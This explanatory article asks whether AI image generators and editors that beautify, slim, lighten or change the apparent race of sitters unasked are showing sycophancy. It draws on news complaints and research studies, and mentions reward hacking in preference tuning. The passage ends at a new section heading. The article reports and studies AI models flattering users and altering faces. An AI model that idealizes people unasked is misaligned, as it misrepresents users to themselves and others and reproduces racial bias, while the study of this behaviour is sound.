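# Idealized portraits from image generators, and whether they are a form of sycophancy

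## What it means for a generated portrait to flatter

Image generators are AI models that make a new picture from a written request, while image editors change an existing photograph according to an instruction. Both make many pictures of people, who tend to look better than real people do. Idealization means systematically making people in pictures more conventionally beautiful when the user did not ask for it. It resembles sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they would like to hear, but an attractive portrait alone is not enough to determine whether the two are the same fault.

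In Marie Claire's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking. At First I Laughed It Off* (2026), magazine editor Mischa Anouk Smith describes posing for a photo in a spotted outfit that summer when a woman walked past with a dalmatian. Smith's boyfriend uploaded the photo to an AI platform and asked it to add a spotted dog. The platform added the dog, but it also gave Smith a beaming smile with straight white teeth, higher cheekbones, smoother skin and tidier eyebrows. She still looked like herself in the picture, and her boyfriend had not noticed any change to her face.

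An editor could also have narrowed the jaw, lightened the skin or taken ten years off that face. Any one of these changes might pass for kinder lighting or a good night's sleep. Smith is the sitter, the real person whose picture the editor was making, and the picture with the dog was supposed to be a likeness, an image meant to show that particular person.

In ordinary English, sycophancy means servile or insincere flattery, usually to gain favor. AI researchers mostly leave out the motive. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as sycophantic if it adapts its output to please users even when the output is then flawed or incorrect. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that experts disagree about which behaviors qualify, but it drew a useful distinction between sycophancy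 toward a user's positions and sycophancy toward the user as a person. Giving up a correct answer because the user objects is the first kind. Calling a weak short story a triumph when the user asked for an honest opinion is the second, and so would be a flattering portrait. ELEPHANT, an existing test for language models, measures "excessive validation of a user's desired self-image", according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). That description would also fit the new cheekbones in Smith's portrait.

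### Four questions to ask of every case

To call a portrait flattering is to make several claims at once, and they need different evidence.

1. Does the image depart from the person or population it should show?
2. Does it depart in a direction people like?
3. Did the making of the model reward approval?
4. Does the shift depend on who is asking, or on whom the picture shows?

A change to a sitter's appearance is flattering only if people generally prefer the result. If an image editor gives the sitter a different nose that people don't generally prefer, it has simply made an error. Researchers therefore have to measure the size of a change separately from whether it makes the sitter look more like what people prefer, and many tests of image editors measure only the size.

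Generated faces may be handsome because the photographs used in training were already handsome, in which case the model has faithfully copied a skewed source. Or approval may have shaped the model, if people clicked on the handsome faces and developers trained it to earn more clicks. The picture looks the same in both cases, but the remedy would be different.

A common test for sycophancy in language models keeps the question fixed and changes the user, for instance by adding a line of biography, to see whether the answer changes. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) classifies sycophantic answers partly by their target, the aspect of the user that the answer shifts toward. An image editor that smooths every face by the same amount, as a soft-focus lens would, has no such target. Edits can also vary with the sitter for reasons unrelated to the sitter's wishes. An editor that lightens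 dark skin more than light skin is biased, but a sitter who never wanted lighter skin has no reason to feel flattered.

On Smith's account the dalmatian picture departed from her face, and in a direction that beauty editors would recognize. It is one anecdote about one sitter on an unnamed platform, so it leaves the questions about training and about other users open. (Friends told Smith of similar experiences, with untidy eyebrows a frequent casualty.)

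### How developers make a generator, and what an editor adds

Image generators are trained on pictures with text attached, and developers discard most of the pictures they collect. The Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, in its *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026), describes collecting 1.6 billion samples and keeping a little over 100 million. Its filters remove duplicates, watermarks, blur, and pictures that score poorly with an aesthetics predictor, a model that estimates how appealing an image is. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), an openly published recipe for a generator, discards any picture that scores below 60 with its chosen predictor. Other AI models then write captions for the remaining pictures from the image alone, describing the visible subjects and their attributes. In a pipeline like this, an automated version of somebody's taste has helped select the pictures before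 the generator is trained on them.

In the most common design, developers add random noise to a picture and train the model to remove it, using the caption as a guide. After enough pictures, the model can start from pure noise and a caption and produce a new image. Developers then fine-tune the model more briefly on much better images. The Xiaohongshu team used 100 million internet images in the first stage, then 50,000 in fine-tuning along with as many synthetic ones, and had people filter that high-resolution set.

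Preference tuning comes last. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) gives the usual reason for it, which is that learning from examples does not fully capture what people prefer, including overall aesthetics. Developers therefore use preference data, which are records of which of several images people chose or ranked higher. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) describes the main collections. Pick-a-Pic shows a user two images with the instruction "Click the image you personally prefer." HPD asks people to rank four images, mentioning personal aesthetic appeal, match to the text and image quality together. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which takes an image and its caption and returns a score predicting how much people will like the image.

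The score then steers the generator. In *DreamLite* (2026), which describes a small generator that runs on the user's own device, the procedure goes like this:

- The generator removes noise from an image up to some intermediate point and predicts the finished picture from there.
- A reward model called HPSv3 scores that predicted picture.
- The training procedure works backward from the score and adjusts the generator so that similar attempts will score higher.

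DreamLite's developers also truncate the reward, partly to limit reward hacking, where a model learns to raise its score without producing anything better. For image editing they use a different reward model, EditReward, which judges whether an edit followed the instruction. Microsoft's *Mage-Flow* (2026) explains that some methods skip the reward model and learn directly from the recorded choices. Mannering and colleagues report that most models on a popular leaderboard for openly downloadable generators have had some form of preference training. If the people choosing between pictures tend to prefer the one with the better-looking person, the score will reflect that preference, even if the training procedure never mentions faces.

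Microsoft's image editor shares its core network with the company's image generator and takes two further inputs, the instruction and an encoded copy of the source photograph. An editor of this kind redraws the whole scene, including any faces, using the photograph as a guide, rather than pasting new objects onto the original. This is probably why a request about a dog can also change a person's face.

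Developers know that editing can make a portrait look less like its subject. They train editing models on pairs of before and after pictures, each with an instruction describing the change. The Xiaohongshu team added a separate penalty that compares matching regions of the model's output and the correct picture, to preserve the person's identity. The team's benchmark also includes beautification as a task. Retouching that someone has requested is not idealization, even when it is heavy.

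*Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) points out that any drift in the face after one edit becomes part of the input to the next, so small errors can accumulate over a session.

### Same-person and population comparisons

A same-person comparison sets a generated or edited image beside a photograph of the same sitter. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) edited 84 portraits, balanced by race, gender and age, using 20 different instructions in each of three editors, which produced 5,040 images. The instructions included showing the sitter as a doctor or a wheelchair user, but none involved changing race, gender or skin tone, so any lightening of the skin was unrequested.

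A population comparison compares generated faces with photographs of real strangers. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compared 51,300 faces from 27 generators with 89,435 photographs from six research collections. The prompts specified details such as occupation, sex and ethnic or national group, but not looks. The result depends heavily on which real people are used for comparison. Most generators scored higher than the research photographs on the main automated measures, but a set of professional fashion models scored higher on average than the generated faces.

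Only the same-person comparison can test a likeness. A generated stranger has no original to compare with, though the image can still misrepresent what nurses or Nigerians look like. Averages can also hide changes to individuals. If an image editor moved every face halfway toward the group's average attractiveness, plain sitters would look more attractive and striking ones less, but the average would stay the same. A population comparison would therefore find no difference, even though almost every portrait would be inaccurate.

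The same-person comparison has its own weakness because the reference is a photograph, not the sitter. A harsh flash or an awkward expression also misrepresents a person, and an edit that corrected either would count as a departure from the photograph. This is a real difficulty with one portrait, but it matters less over thousands of edits, since bad lighting in the originals does not explain why faces would keep changing in the same direction.

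### What the instruments measure

The most direct way to learn whether people find a face attractive is to ask them. Alvero and colleagues had 550 adults in the United States rate 1,374 faces, some generated and some photographed, for attractiveness from 1 to 7. They cropped each face to an oval so that hair, clothes and background would not influence the ratings. The ratings measure what American adults in 2026 find attractive in a cropped face, which is narrower than "beauty" but at least concerns human perception.

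People tend to credit attractive people with unrelated good qualities, such as honesty or competence. This halo effect complicates ratings of anything about a face other than its attractiveness. For example, someone judging a job applicant's trustworthiness may partly be judging how attractive the applicant is.

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so large studies often rely on attractiveness predictors, which are models trained on human ratings to estimate how attractive people would find a face. Each predictor reflects the standards of the people who rated its training images. Alvero and colleagues used three, trained on Chinese observers' ratings of Asian and white faces (SCUT), ratings of a multi-ethnic collection of faces (MEBeauty), and "attractive" labels on photographs of celebrities. On the same generated faces, the Chinese-trained predictor scored men slightly higher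 than women, while the multi-ethnic one scored women much higher than men. Because the predictors reflect different tastes, Alvero and colleagues treat all such scores as measures of particular standards, not as the truth about anyone's looks.

The predictors also match human opinion only loosely. Their correlations with the American ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.61, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squared, these figures mean that a predictor accounts for roughly 23% to 37% of the variation in human ratings. The predictors are therefore accurate enough to compare large groups of faces, but not nearly accurate enough to judge a single portrait.

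Estimates of age and skin lightness also describe the picture, though they sound more objective. An age estimator estimates how old a face looks. A skin-lightness estimate is based on the colors in the image, so brighter lighting can raise it without a change in complexion.

Researchers often measure likeness by face-recognition similarity. A recognition model converts each of two faces into a list of numbers, and the score reflects how closely the lists match. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026), similarity to the original fell by roughly 22% to 32% over four successive edits for most models, but this doesn't show whether the faces became prettier, plainer or merely different. A high score can also mislead. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026), a study of previews for cosmetic surgery, found the highest similarity, 0.862, for an editor called FLUX 3,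 which had mostly returned the photograph unchanged when asked for a facelift.

Model judges, the newest of these tools, score images in place of human raters and can cover far more images than a panel could. Seo and colleagues used two of them to score each edit from 1 to 5, then had people score a sample. For skin tone, 3 meant no change and higher scores meant lightening. On the same 500 pictures, the judges' averages for the three editors ranged from 3.46 to 3.64, and the human averages from 3.18 to 3.22. Both show lightening, but the judges' averages show more than twice as much. When a study relies on model judges alone, the direction of its findings therefore deserves more trust than the magnitude.

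These instruments use different scales, so researchers need a common unit for the gap between two groups. The usual one is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

d = (average of generated faces − average of photographed faces) ÷ standard deviation

When the groups differ in spread, researchers pool the two standard deviations into one. If photographed faces average 3 on a seven-point scale, generated faces average 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1, then d = 1. If both sets of scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve with equal spread, about 84% of the generated faces score above the photographed average. The share is 69% at d = 0.5 and 58% at d = 0.2, which is close to the 50% expected if there were no difference.

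Even when d = 1, the two groups overlap a good deal. If you draw one face at random from each group in the toy case, the real one will score higher about one time in four. Real data also differ from the toy case. Alvero and colleagues found that scores for generated faces varied more than scores for photographs, with 1.53 times the variance (the square of the standard deviation) under the Chinese-trained predictor and 2.79 times under the multi-ethnic one. The 84% is therefore a guide to how big a d of 1 is, not a count of faces in any actual study.

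## AI headshots of real people: complaints and an experiment

On July 14, 2023, Rona Wang, a 24-year-old computer science graduate of MIT, uploaded a selfie to an image tool called Playground AI to make a picture for LinkedIn. In the selfie, she was smiling in a red MIT sweatshirt. According to Inquirer Technology's *AI photo editor turns Asian into white woman*, she asked the tool to turn "the girl from the original photo" into a professional profile photo. She had expected a blazer or a tidier background, but the tool provided neither and returned nearly the same picture with a different face. In *Colorless*, a short story with an introduction about the incident, Wang (2024) lists lighter skin and hair, blue eyes and a reshaped nose. Wang, who is Asian American, looked white in the new picture.

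Playground AI's founder, Suhail Doshi, replied to Wang on Twitter within two hours. According to The Boston Globe's *An MIT student asked AI to make her headshot more ‘professional.’* (2023), he wrote that the models "aren't instructable like that" and would pick up "any generic thing based on the prompt." He said the product could not restyle a face while preserving the person's identity, and that the company was displeased with the result and hoped to fix it. On this account, the tool responded to the word "professional" by generating the kind of face usually associated with it, without preserving Wang's own features. Wang similarly suggested that the developers might have trained the tool on "professional" photographs of mostly white people, though she acknowledged that the result might have been a blip.

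Wang's picture is a poor example of flattery. She told the Globe that it was funny but also "kind of offensive," and she never used it. A tool tuned to please her would probably not have changed her race, so bias in the training photographs explains the case better than sycophancy does.

The complaints about Remini, a photo app popular on TikTok that same month, concern something closer to flattery. *Gen Zers are using apps like Remini and Canva to turn selfies* (Hagy, 2023) reports that users uploaded eight to 12 photos of themselves, selected their gender and picked a "model image" with the style and composition they wanted. The app then generated new portraits. Skin could come out unnaturally smooth. One TikTok user wrote that the app had made her "about 105lbs," and another replied that it had taken 50 pounds off her. Some users called the app "fatphobic." *TikTokers are flocking to the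 viral photo app Remini* (Weiss) also reports complaints that the app was editing bodies beyond recognition.

The model image may explain some of this, because if the app took the pose and clothes from a picture of a slim model, it could easily have copied some of the model's figure too, whatever the user weighed. Complaints about other services also varied. Michigan Public (2023) reported that some headshot websites made women look curvier than they are. A journalist for GZERO Media (2024) downloaded 100 pictures from each of two services and found that they generally slimmed him, squared his jaw and sharpened his cheekbones. His wife's comments on the pictures included "That looks like you!" and "Oh, he's cute. I like him."

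In all these cases, the user had asked for a better portrait. In Marie Claire's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking*, Mischa Anouk Smith's boyfriend asked only for a dalmatian, but the platform also gave her whiter teeth and higher cheekbones. Those changes are harder to excuse as an interpretation of the request. At her friends' suggestion, Smith then had the platform turn her into Cruella de Vil. It added a bad wig, but also made her smile tighter and her skin tauter than before. If the platform was working from its own first picture, it may have compounded the earlier changes.

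### What a complaint can establish

Doshi declined an interview with the Globe but asked in reply whether he should conclude that a die was biased toward 1 if he rolled it once and got a 1.

One picture cannot show how often Playground AI turned Asian sitters white. It does show that the tool could do so in response to an ordinary request, which matters for a product that people might use for job applications. Testing whether the tool is biased would require giving it the same photograph many times, and then photographs of many other people. If it merely failed to preserve faces, it should also have made some white sitters look Asian. Seo and colleagues ran roughly this kind of test by editing a balanced set of portraits, and their results allow an estimate of how often editors lighten skin.

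The amount of press coverage doesn't show how often this happens, because a single image can prompt many articles. Wang's picture drew six million views on social media. OECD's *AI Image Generator Alters Asian Student's Race in Headshot, Exposing Racial Bias*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, links to 11 news articles about it, from Futurism to News18 India, along with several unrelated ones about Zoom's privacy policy.

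TikTok posts about Remini don't show how often it slims people, because the number of satisfied or indifferent users is unknown. The app has more than 100 million installs on Google's app store alone. If it visibly slimmed one in a thousand of those users, 100,000 people would have had something to post about, and TikTok would have looked much the same as if it had slimmed everyone.

Complaints can also understate a problem. People post startling or insulting results, but are less likely to complain about a picture that makes them look slightly better. Some changes go unnoticed, and Smith's boyfriend didn't notice hers. Complaints are least likely to reveal subtle idealization, so it takes an experiment to find out whether AI headshots make people look better to others.

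### An experiment with 12 sitters

*Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (Long, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used Remini itself. The researchers surveyed 817 American adults in December 2023. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the most favorable analysis afterward. The sitters were 12 people who appear in free stock photographs. For each, the team gathered at least eight photographs, the minimum Remini needed, and had the app generate new portraits. They paired one of these with a real professional photograph of the same person.

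The experiment used a 2 × 2 design that varied the picture and its caption independently. Participants saw either AI portraits or real photographs, and the captions credited the pictures either to an AI tool working from real photos of the person or to a fictitious photography agency, Stunning Headshots LLC. About half the participants therefore read a false caption, which let the researchers separate the effect of the picture from the effect of believing that AI had made it. Each participant saw pictures of three of the 12 sitters, all with the same combination of picture type and caption.

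Participants rated the quality of each photo from 1 to 7, and the person in it from 1 to 9 on a list of adjectives. "Social attractiveness" was the average of three ratings: attractive, likable, and warm or sympathetic. "Trustworthiness" was the average of the ratings for competent, trustworthy, honest, dependable and reliable.

| Rating | Effect of an AI picture | Effect of an AI caption |
|---|---|---|
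| Photo quality (1–7) | +0.21 (p = .005) | −0.15 (p = .041) |
| Social attractiveness (1–9) | +0.11 (p = .313) | −0.02 (p = .856) |
| Trustworthiness (1–9) | +0.12 (p = .306) | −0.05 (p = .655) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually look for one below .05. Participants rated the AI pictures as slightly better photographs, by about 0.16 standard deviations, but the AI caption cancelled most of that gain. When both were captioned honestly, AI portraits rated only about 0.06 points higher than professional photographs, a negligible difference. Neither the pictures nor the captions reliably changed what participants thought of the person.

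In an exploratory analysis, participants who said they knew little about AI gave lower ratings to both the labeled pictures and the people in them, while those who said they knew a lot rated labeled AI pictures more favorably. Long and colleagues treat this pattern cautiously because they measured knowledge with a single self-assessment after the main task.

The result for social attractiveness rules out a large effect. The standard error is 0.11, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to +0.33 on the nine-point scale. The top of that range is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. If Remini had made ordinary-looking professionals look like fashion models, and viewers had rated them as more socially attractive as a result, the experiment should have detected the effect.

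The experiment could have missed a small effect. According to the researchers' simulations, it had a 73% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points in social attractiveness and a 39% chance of detecting 0.2. Measured in standard deviations, the range for social attractiveness includes an effect as large as the one on photo quality, so the experiment does not establish that AI improved ratings of the photograph more than ratings of the person.

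Comparing the AI portraits with professional stock photos also made a difference harder to find. Professional photographers use lighting, angle and timing to make sitters look good, and people in stock photos may already be photogenic. Long and colleagues call this a conservative test. However, most Remini customers were replacing a selfie, and the experiment did not compare the AI portraits with selfies.

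Social attractiveness is also a broader measure than physical beauty, because it averages ratings for three adjectives. If Remini made the sitters prettier and this raised only the "attractive" rating, by a third of a point, the average would rise by about 0.11. The researchers observed a rise of that size and could not distinguish it from zero. The halo effect makes this explanation less likely, because it should have raised the other two ratings as well. Only a separate result for "attractive" could settle the question, and the main analysis uses the average.

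Remini produces several portraits at a time, and the researchers kept those that resembled the professional photograph in composition and expression and looked enough like the sitter for an ordinary person to accept. This was sensible for a study of captions, but it probably removed the portraits that had changed the sitter most. The researchers also cropped the pictures to a square centered on the face, which would have cut out much of any slimming of the body, a change TikTok users had complained about.

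Long and colleagues infer from the flat ratings that the AI had not altered the sitters' appearance too fundamentally. The ratings cannot really support this, because a face can change a good deal without becoming more or less appealing. Participants saw either the AI portrait or the photograph, never both, and nobody tested whether people would recognize the two as the same person. One of the four statements used for the photo-quality score was that the picture accurately represented the person in it, but participants who had never met the sitter could only guess whether it did.

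The experiment answers a narrow question fairly well: a carefully chosen 2023 Remini headshot did not make strangers think much better of a person than a professional photograph did. (Alvero and colleagues studied a different effect, finding that people who had seen AI-generated faces gave real candidates lower ratings.) But the experiment did not include the opinions of the 12 sitters, which matter most commercially because the person in a headshot is usually the one who decides whether to pay for it.

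### How sitters judge pictures of themselves

In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2008), the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch tested whether people know what they look like. Epley told The University of Chicago Magazine's *Face-off* that they chose faces because most claims people make about themselves are hard to check. It is difficult to disprove a man's claim that he is an above-average driver, but researchers can compare what he thinks he looks like with a photograph.

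Scientific American's *You Are Less Beautiful Than You Think* describes the procedure. The researchers photographed each participant and used a computer to make more attractive and less attractive versions of the picture. They then asked participants to pick out the original from the whole set. Participants tended to pick one of the more attractive versions.

To check whether the computer's attractive versions simply looked more natural than the originals, the researchers repeated the test with the face of a stranger whom the participant had met three weeks earlier. This time participants tended to choose the true photograph, so the error was specific to their own faces. Participants were also quicker to recognize the improved versions of themselves, which suggests that they believed their answers and were not just being vain in front of an experimenter. *‘Magic cosmetic fillers’*, a later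 paper on self-recognition, notes that the bias was linked to measures of self-worth.

An image editor that slightly improves a face may therefore produce a picture that the person pictured sincerely considers more accurate than the photograph. Suppose a company wanted honest likenesses and asked each customer, "Does this look like you?" Customers would still favor mildly idealized pictures, and a model trained on their answers would learn to idealize even though nobody had asked for flattery.

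The effect must have a limit, because Wang and the TikTok users had no trouble rejecting their pictures. Smith noticed even subtle changes at once, which is harder to explain, but she knew what the original photo looked like and that one dog should have been the only difference. Someone who receives a new portrait from Remini has no original to compare it with.

People are also poor at predicting how others will see them. In another of Epley's experiments, described in Nautilus' *You're a Bad Judge of How Good Looking You Are*, students looked at a photograph he had just taken of them and guessed, on a scale from 0 to 10, how attractive someone of the opposite sex would find them. Their guesses were not significantly better than chance. In a study described in Scientific American's *Do Selfies Make You Look Bad?*, students took a selfie while a researcher took a nearly identical picture of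 them. Those who took selfies regularly thought they looked more attractive and likable in the selfie, but other people found them less likable and more narcissistic in it.

The most useful evidence for a headshot app is about choosing among several pictures. In *Choosing face*, White, Sutherland and Burton (2017) collected 12 Facebook photographs from each of 102 students. The students said how likely they would be to use each picture of themselves on Facebook, on a dating site and on a professional network, and named the pictures they were most and least likely to use. They then did the same for pictures of a student of the same gender they did not know. Strangers recruited online later rated the pictures from 1 to 9 for traits such as attractiveness, trustworthiness and competence.

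The students preferred pictures of themselves that looked good to them, but other people only partly agreed. Their preferences had an average correlation of 0.51 with their own ratings of the pictures, but only 0.17 with the ratings of 160 strangers who saw the full set. Preferences among pictures of somebody else matched the strangers' ratings a little better, at 0.23.

In a second experiment, 432 new raters judged only the pictures that students had named as their most and least likely choices. Selection made a difference even without editing. Averaged over pictures that students had chosen for themselves and for others, the most preferred dating picture scored 0.48 points higher for attractiveness than the least preferred one. For professional networks, the difference was 0.25 points for attractiveness and 1.03 for competence. Someone asking for a LinkedIn photo mostly wants to look capable,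 so an app that responds by making them more attractive only partly meets the request.

Raters again preferred the pictures that other people had chosen, but only for trustworthiness and competence. Attractiveness ratings did not differ significantly. White and colleagues point out that this counts against the idea that people misjudge their own photos because they see themselves too favorably. That bias should have affected attractiveness as well.

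An app that offers 100 portraits and lets the customer keep one can produce idealized profile pictures even if its generator doesn't idealize. Suppose the generator's errors are random, so that half the portraits look better than the customer and half look worse. The customer will tend to keep one of the better ones. If appeal follows a bell curve, the best of 100 portraits will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the correlations from White and colleagues' first experiment gives a rough estimate of the gain from choosing, which is about 1.3 standard deviations as judged by the customer and about 0.4 as judged by strangers. These figures are only illustrative, because the correlations come from real photographs of 19-year-olds and average over several traits, but they suggest that the customer will be more impressed than anyone who later sees the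 profile.

The customer's choice is also preference data. If a company tuned its generator on these choices, the generator would gradually produce more portraits like the ones customers pick, so later customers would receive flattering portraits before choosing anything. The tuning would favor what customers like to see in themselves, which according to these studies is a poor guide to what they look like and only a fair guide to what impresses other people.

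A company that wanted accurate likenesses would do better to ask someone other than the person pictured. White and colleagues cite an earlier study by White, Burton and Kemp in which people chose the photographs they thought looked most like them. Strangers given the same task picked photographs that were closer to the sitters' current appearance.

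## Tests of what image editors do to a supplied face

Someone who orders a headshot has asked for a better picture, so it is hard to tell which changes to the face were unwanted. An image editor is easier to test. If a user asks only for a hat and the editor also changes the sitter's nose, the editor has made an error. Researchers have run large tests of this kind, but they have looked mostly at skin tone, apparent race and hair, not beauty.

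Seo and colleagues drew their 84 portraits from FairFace, a public collection of faces labeled by race, gender and age. They used one photograph for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands, from 20s to over 70. A reviewer picked sharp, evenly lit photographs of people facing the camera with a neutral or mildly positive expression. The three editors (FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit) are openly downloadable, and each edited every portrait once per instruction.

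Half of the 20 instructions gave the sitter an occupation, such as chief executive, airport security supervisor, housekeeper or fashion model. The others suggested age, disability or hardship, for instance by placing the sitter where people were handing out free meals. These requests are very different from a simple edit such as adding a dog. The one for the executive asks for "formal business attire, confident posture, and a composed facial expression," which could lead the editor to draw on pictures of executives in its training data. Seo and colleagues chose such instructions to stress-test the editors, so their percentages don't estimate how often everyday edits go wrong.

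Two model judges, Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview and GPT-5-mini, compared each result with the original and scored it from 1 to 5 on five scales:

- **Edit success:** 1 means that the editor ignored the instruction, 5 that it carried it out fully.
- **Skin tone:** 1 is much darker, 3 is no change and 5 is much lighter, by at least two shades.
- **Race change** and **gender change:** 1 means the same as before, 3 is ambiguous and 5 is a complete change.
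- **Age:** 1 is at least 15 years younger, 3 is within five years of the original and 5 is at least 15 years older.

### Skin tone and apparent race

The judges scored 62% to 71% of the pictures as lighter than the original, depending on the editor. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black sitters, 54% for East Asian sitters and 44% for White sitters. Since even White sitters came out lighter nearly half the time, the editors may have been brightening everyone somewhat, and darker-skinned people more. Pale skin also has less room to get lighter, which could explain part of the gap.

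Seo and colleagues counted a change of race whenever the score was 3 or higher, so the count includes faces that had only become ambiguous. The average rate across the image editors was 14% for Indian people and 1% for White people.

| Sitter's race | Average | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 13.8% | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Latino | 13.7% | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
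| Middle Eastern | 13.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Black | 12.8% | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 11.6% | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| East Asian | 5.6% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| White | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The editors almost never changed the race of white sitters, so the race changes can't be explained just by a general failure to preserve faces. The rates of 2% to 10% for East Asian sitters suggest that changes like the one Playground AI made to Rona Wang's photo in 2023 are uncommon but not extremely rare, at least with these newer editors.

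In the examples that Seo and colleagues describe, the editors changed more than skin color. When an editor portrayed a Black woman in her thirties as an executive, it lightened her skin from deep brown to medium tan and changed the texture of her hair. An Indian man in his fifties had lighter skin and a narrower nose when portrayed as a surgeon. In a side experiment, the team gave two of the editors photographs of a man and a woman together with a sentence about an occupation, and the results matched the gender stereotype 84% to 86% of the time. Most of the sentences contained "he" or "she," so this figure is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it appears.

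Each racial group has only 12 photographs, so a single portrait that changed race under all 20 instructions would add more than eight percentage points to its group's rate. The gap between White sitters and everyone else is too consistent to come from one unusual photograph, but the order of the other groups could easily change with different sitters. Agreement between the three editors adds little support for that order, since they all edited the same 12 faces in each group.

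### Human raters saw less lightening

The percentages for lightening come from the model judges alone. The human raters' averages for skin tone were about 3.2, equivalent to rating one picture in five as slightly lighter and the rest as unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with lightening in two thirds of the pictures.

One reason for the discrepancy may be how the team combined the judges' scores. When the two judges differed by one point, the team averaged their scores and always rounded up. A picture scored 3 and 4 got a 4 and counted as lighter, while a picture scored 2 and 3 got a 3 and counted as unchanged. The rounding also raised the count of race changes, because a 2 and a 3 became a 3. The team also told the judges each sitter's race before they compared the pictures, which could have influenced what they reported.

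The evidence for a disparity between groups is stronger. The human ratings for skin tone differed significantly by the sitter's race (p < .001) and between White sitters and all others (p = .020). These tests establish a difference, but they don't show that it is as large as the judges' scores imply. For race change, the average human ratings (1.39 to 1.52) were close to the judges' (1.36 to 1.62).

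The lighter skin could be due to brighter lighting, which would be appropriate when an editor moves someone into an operating room or a fashion shoot. Seo and colleagues didn't control for this. They recommend that later studies measure skin color directly, but that wouldn't rule out lighting, because the measured color depends on it. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), a study of models that score images, shows that measurements involving skin lightness can be misleading. Those models appeared to have a strong preference related to skin lightness when they scored generated faces, but it almost disappeared with real photographs. The study attributes the difference to how the generator rendered the faces.

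Lighting may well explain some of the skin lightening, including much of it in White sitters. But lighting can't narrow a nose or change hair texture, so it is a poor explanation for the changes in apparent race.

Neither the judges nor the people saw much change in age. Their average scores ranged from 2.87 to 3.09, where 3 means no change. But those averages include one instruction to show the sitter 30 years older and another to show signs of age-related strain. If those two scored 5 and 4, the judges' scores for the other 18 instructions would average about 2.7 to 2.8. That would mean the editors made sitters look slightly younger when the instructions didn't ask for a change in age.

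The study gives good evidence that editors change faces, and change some people's faces more than others'. It can't show whether anyone would like the edited faces better, because none of the five scales measures attractiveness.

### Two ways to protect the face

As a possible remedy, Seo and colleagues also had a language model describe each sitter's skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features, and they put a short version before the instruction. The one for a Black woman in her thirties began "Maintain the person's deep brown skin with warm undertones." The descriptions avoided racial labels, which might have triggered the stereotypes the team was trying to suppress. The team then repeated the edits with everything else unchanged.

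Of the editors tested, FLUX.2-dev had changed apparent race the most. When it had a description, its race-change scores fell by 1.48 points for Black sitters, 1.23 for Indian sitters, 0.56 for East Asian sitters and 0.06 for White sitters, whose apparent race it had barely changed without one. Lightening also fell, by 0.72 points for Black sitters and 0.03 for White sitters. Human raters also saw less change to the sitters' identity when the editor had a description.

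The direction of this result is believable, but the size is not. Across the seven groups, the reported cuts in race change average 0.87 points. FLUX.2-dev's average score before the remedy was 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so in a balanced sample the average could not have fallen by more than 0.62. Similarly, the cuts in gender change average 0.52, when the most possible was 0.41. Perhaps the team calculated these averages from a subset of pictures that had changed, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

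The remedy also lowered edit success by an average of 0.43 points, so the editor preserved faces partly by making less of the requested edit. The same trade-off appears between editors. Step1X-Edit had one of the lowest rates of race change, but it also ignored or barely attempted 22% of its instructions, compared with 6% for FLUX.2-dev and 3% for Qwen-Image-Edit.

It is odd that the descriptions worked at all, since the photograph already showed the woman's deep brown skin and the description only repeated it. This suggests that the editor could have kept her skin tone without the description, but relied too heavily on the text. Needing descriptions also means that the people whose faces change most have to type the most to prevent it. Seo and colleagues conclude that developers should make editors preserve these features by default.

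Explicit instructions don't always stop image editors from beautifying a face. *Localize, Don't Beautify* tested five commercial editors on previews of cosmetic surgery to the jaw and neck or to the nose. The editors, all current in November 2026, were two versions of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6, Google's Nano Banana 2.1, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro and Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3. Early trials had produced smoother skin, brighter teeth and slightly larger eyes, so every prompt in the main test listed beauty filters, skin smoothing, airbrushing and wrinkle removal among the things to avoid. In the examples shown, editors still smoothed foreheads and the skin around the eyes. In the typical edit, the part of the face that should have stayed the same changed nearly half as much in color as the part named in the prompt.

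To keep the rest of the photograph unchanged, the study used a program that cut the requested region out of the edited picture, aligned it with the original and blended it in. The measured change outside the region fell from 3.14 to 0.04, while the change inside it hardly fell. With a tool like this, Mischa Anouk Smith's boyfriend could have kept the dalmatian without altering her face. Pasting doesn't help when the request affects the whole face, as with a new pose or different lighting.

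Of these tests, this one comes closest to showing an editor beautifying someone, but it is small. It used 15 synthetic faces and generated one picture for each combination of face, editor and method, and nobody rated the results for attractiveness. A request to tighten an aging jaw may also steer an editor toward a younger face in general, which a request for a dog would not.

### A million edits of celebrities

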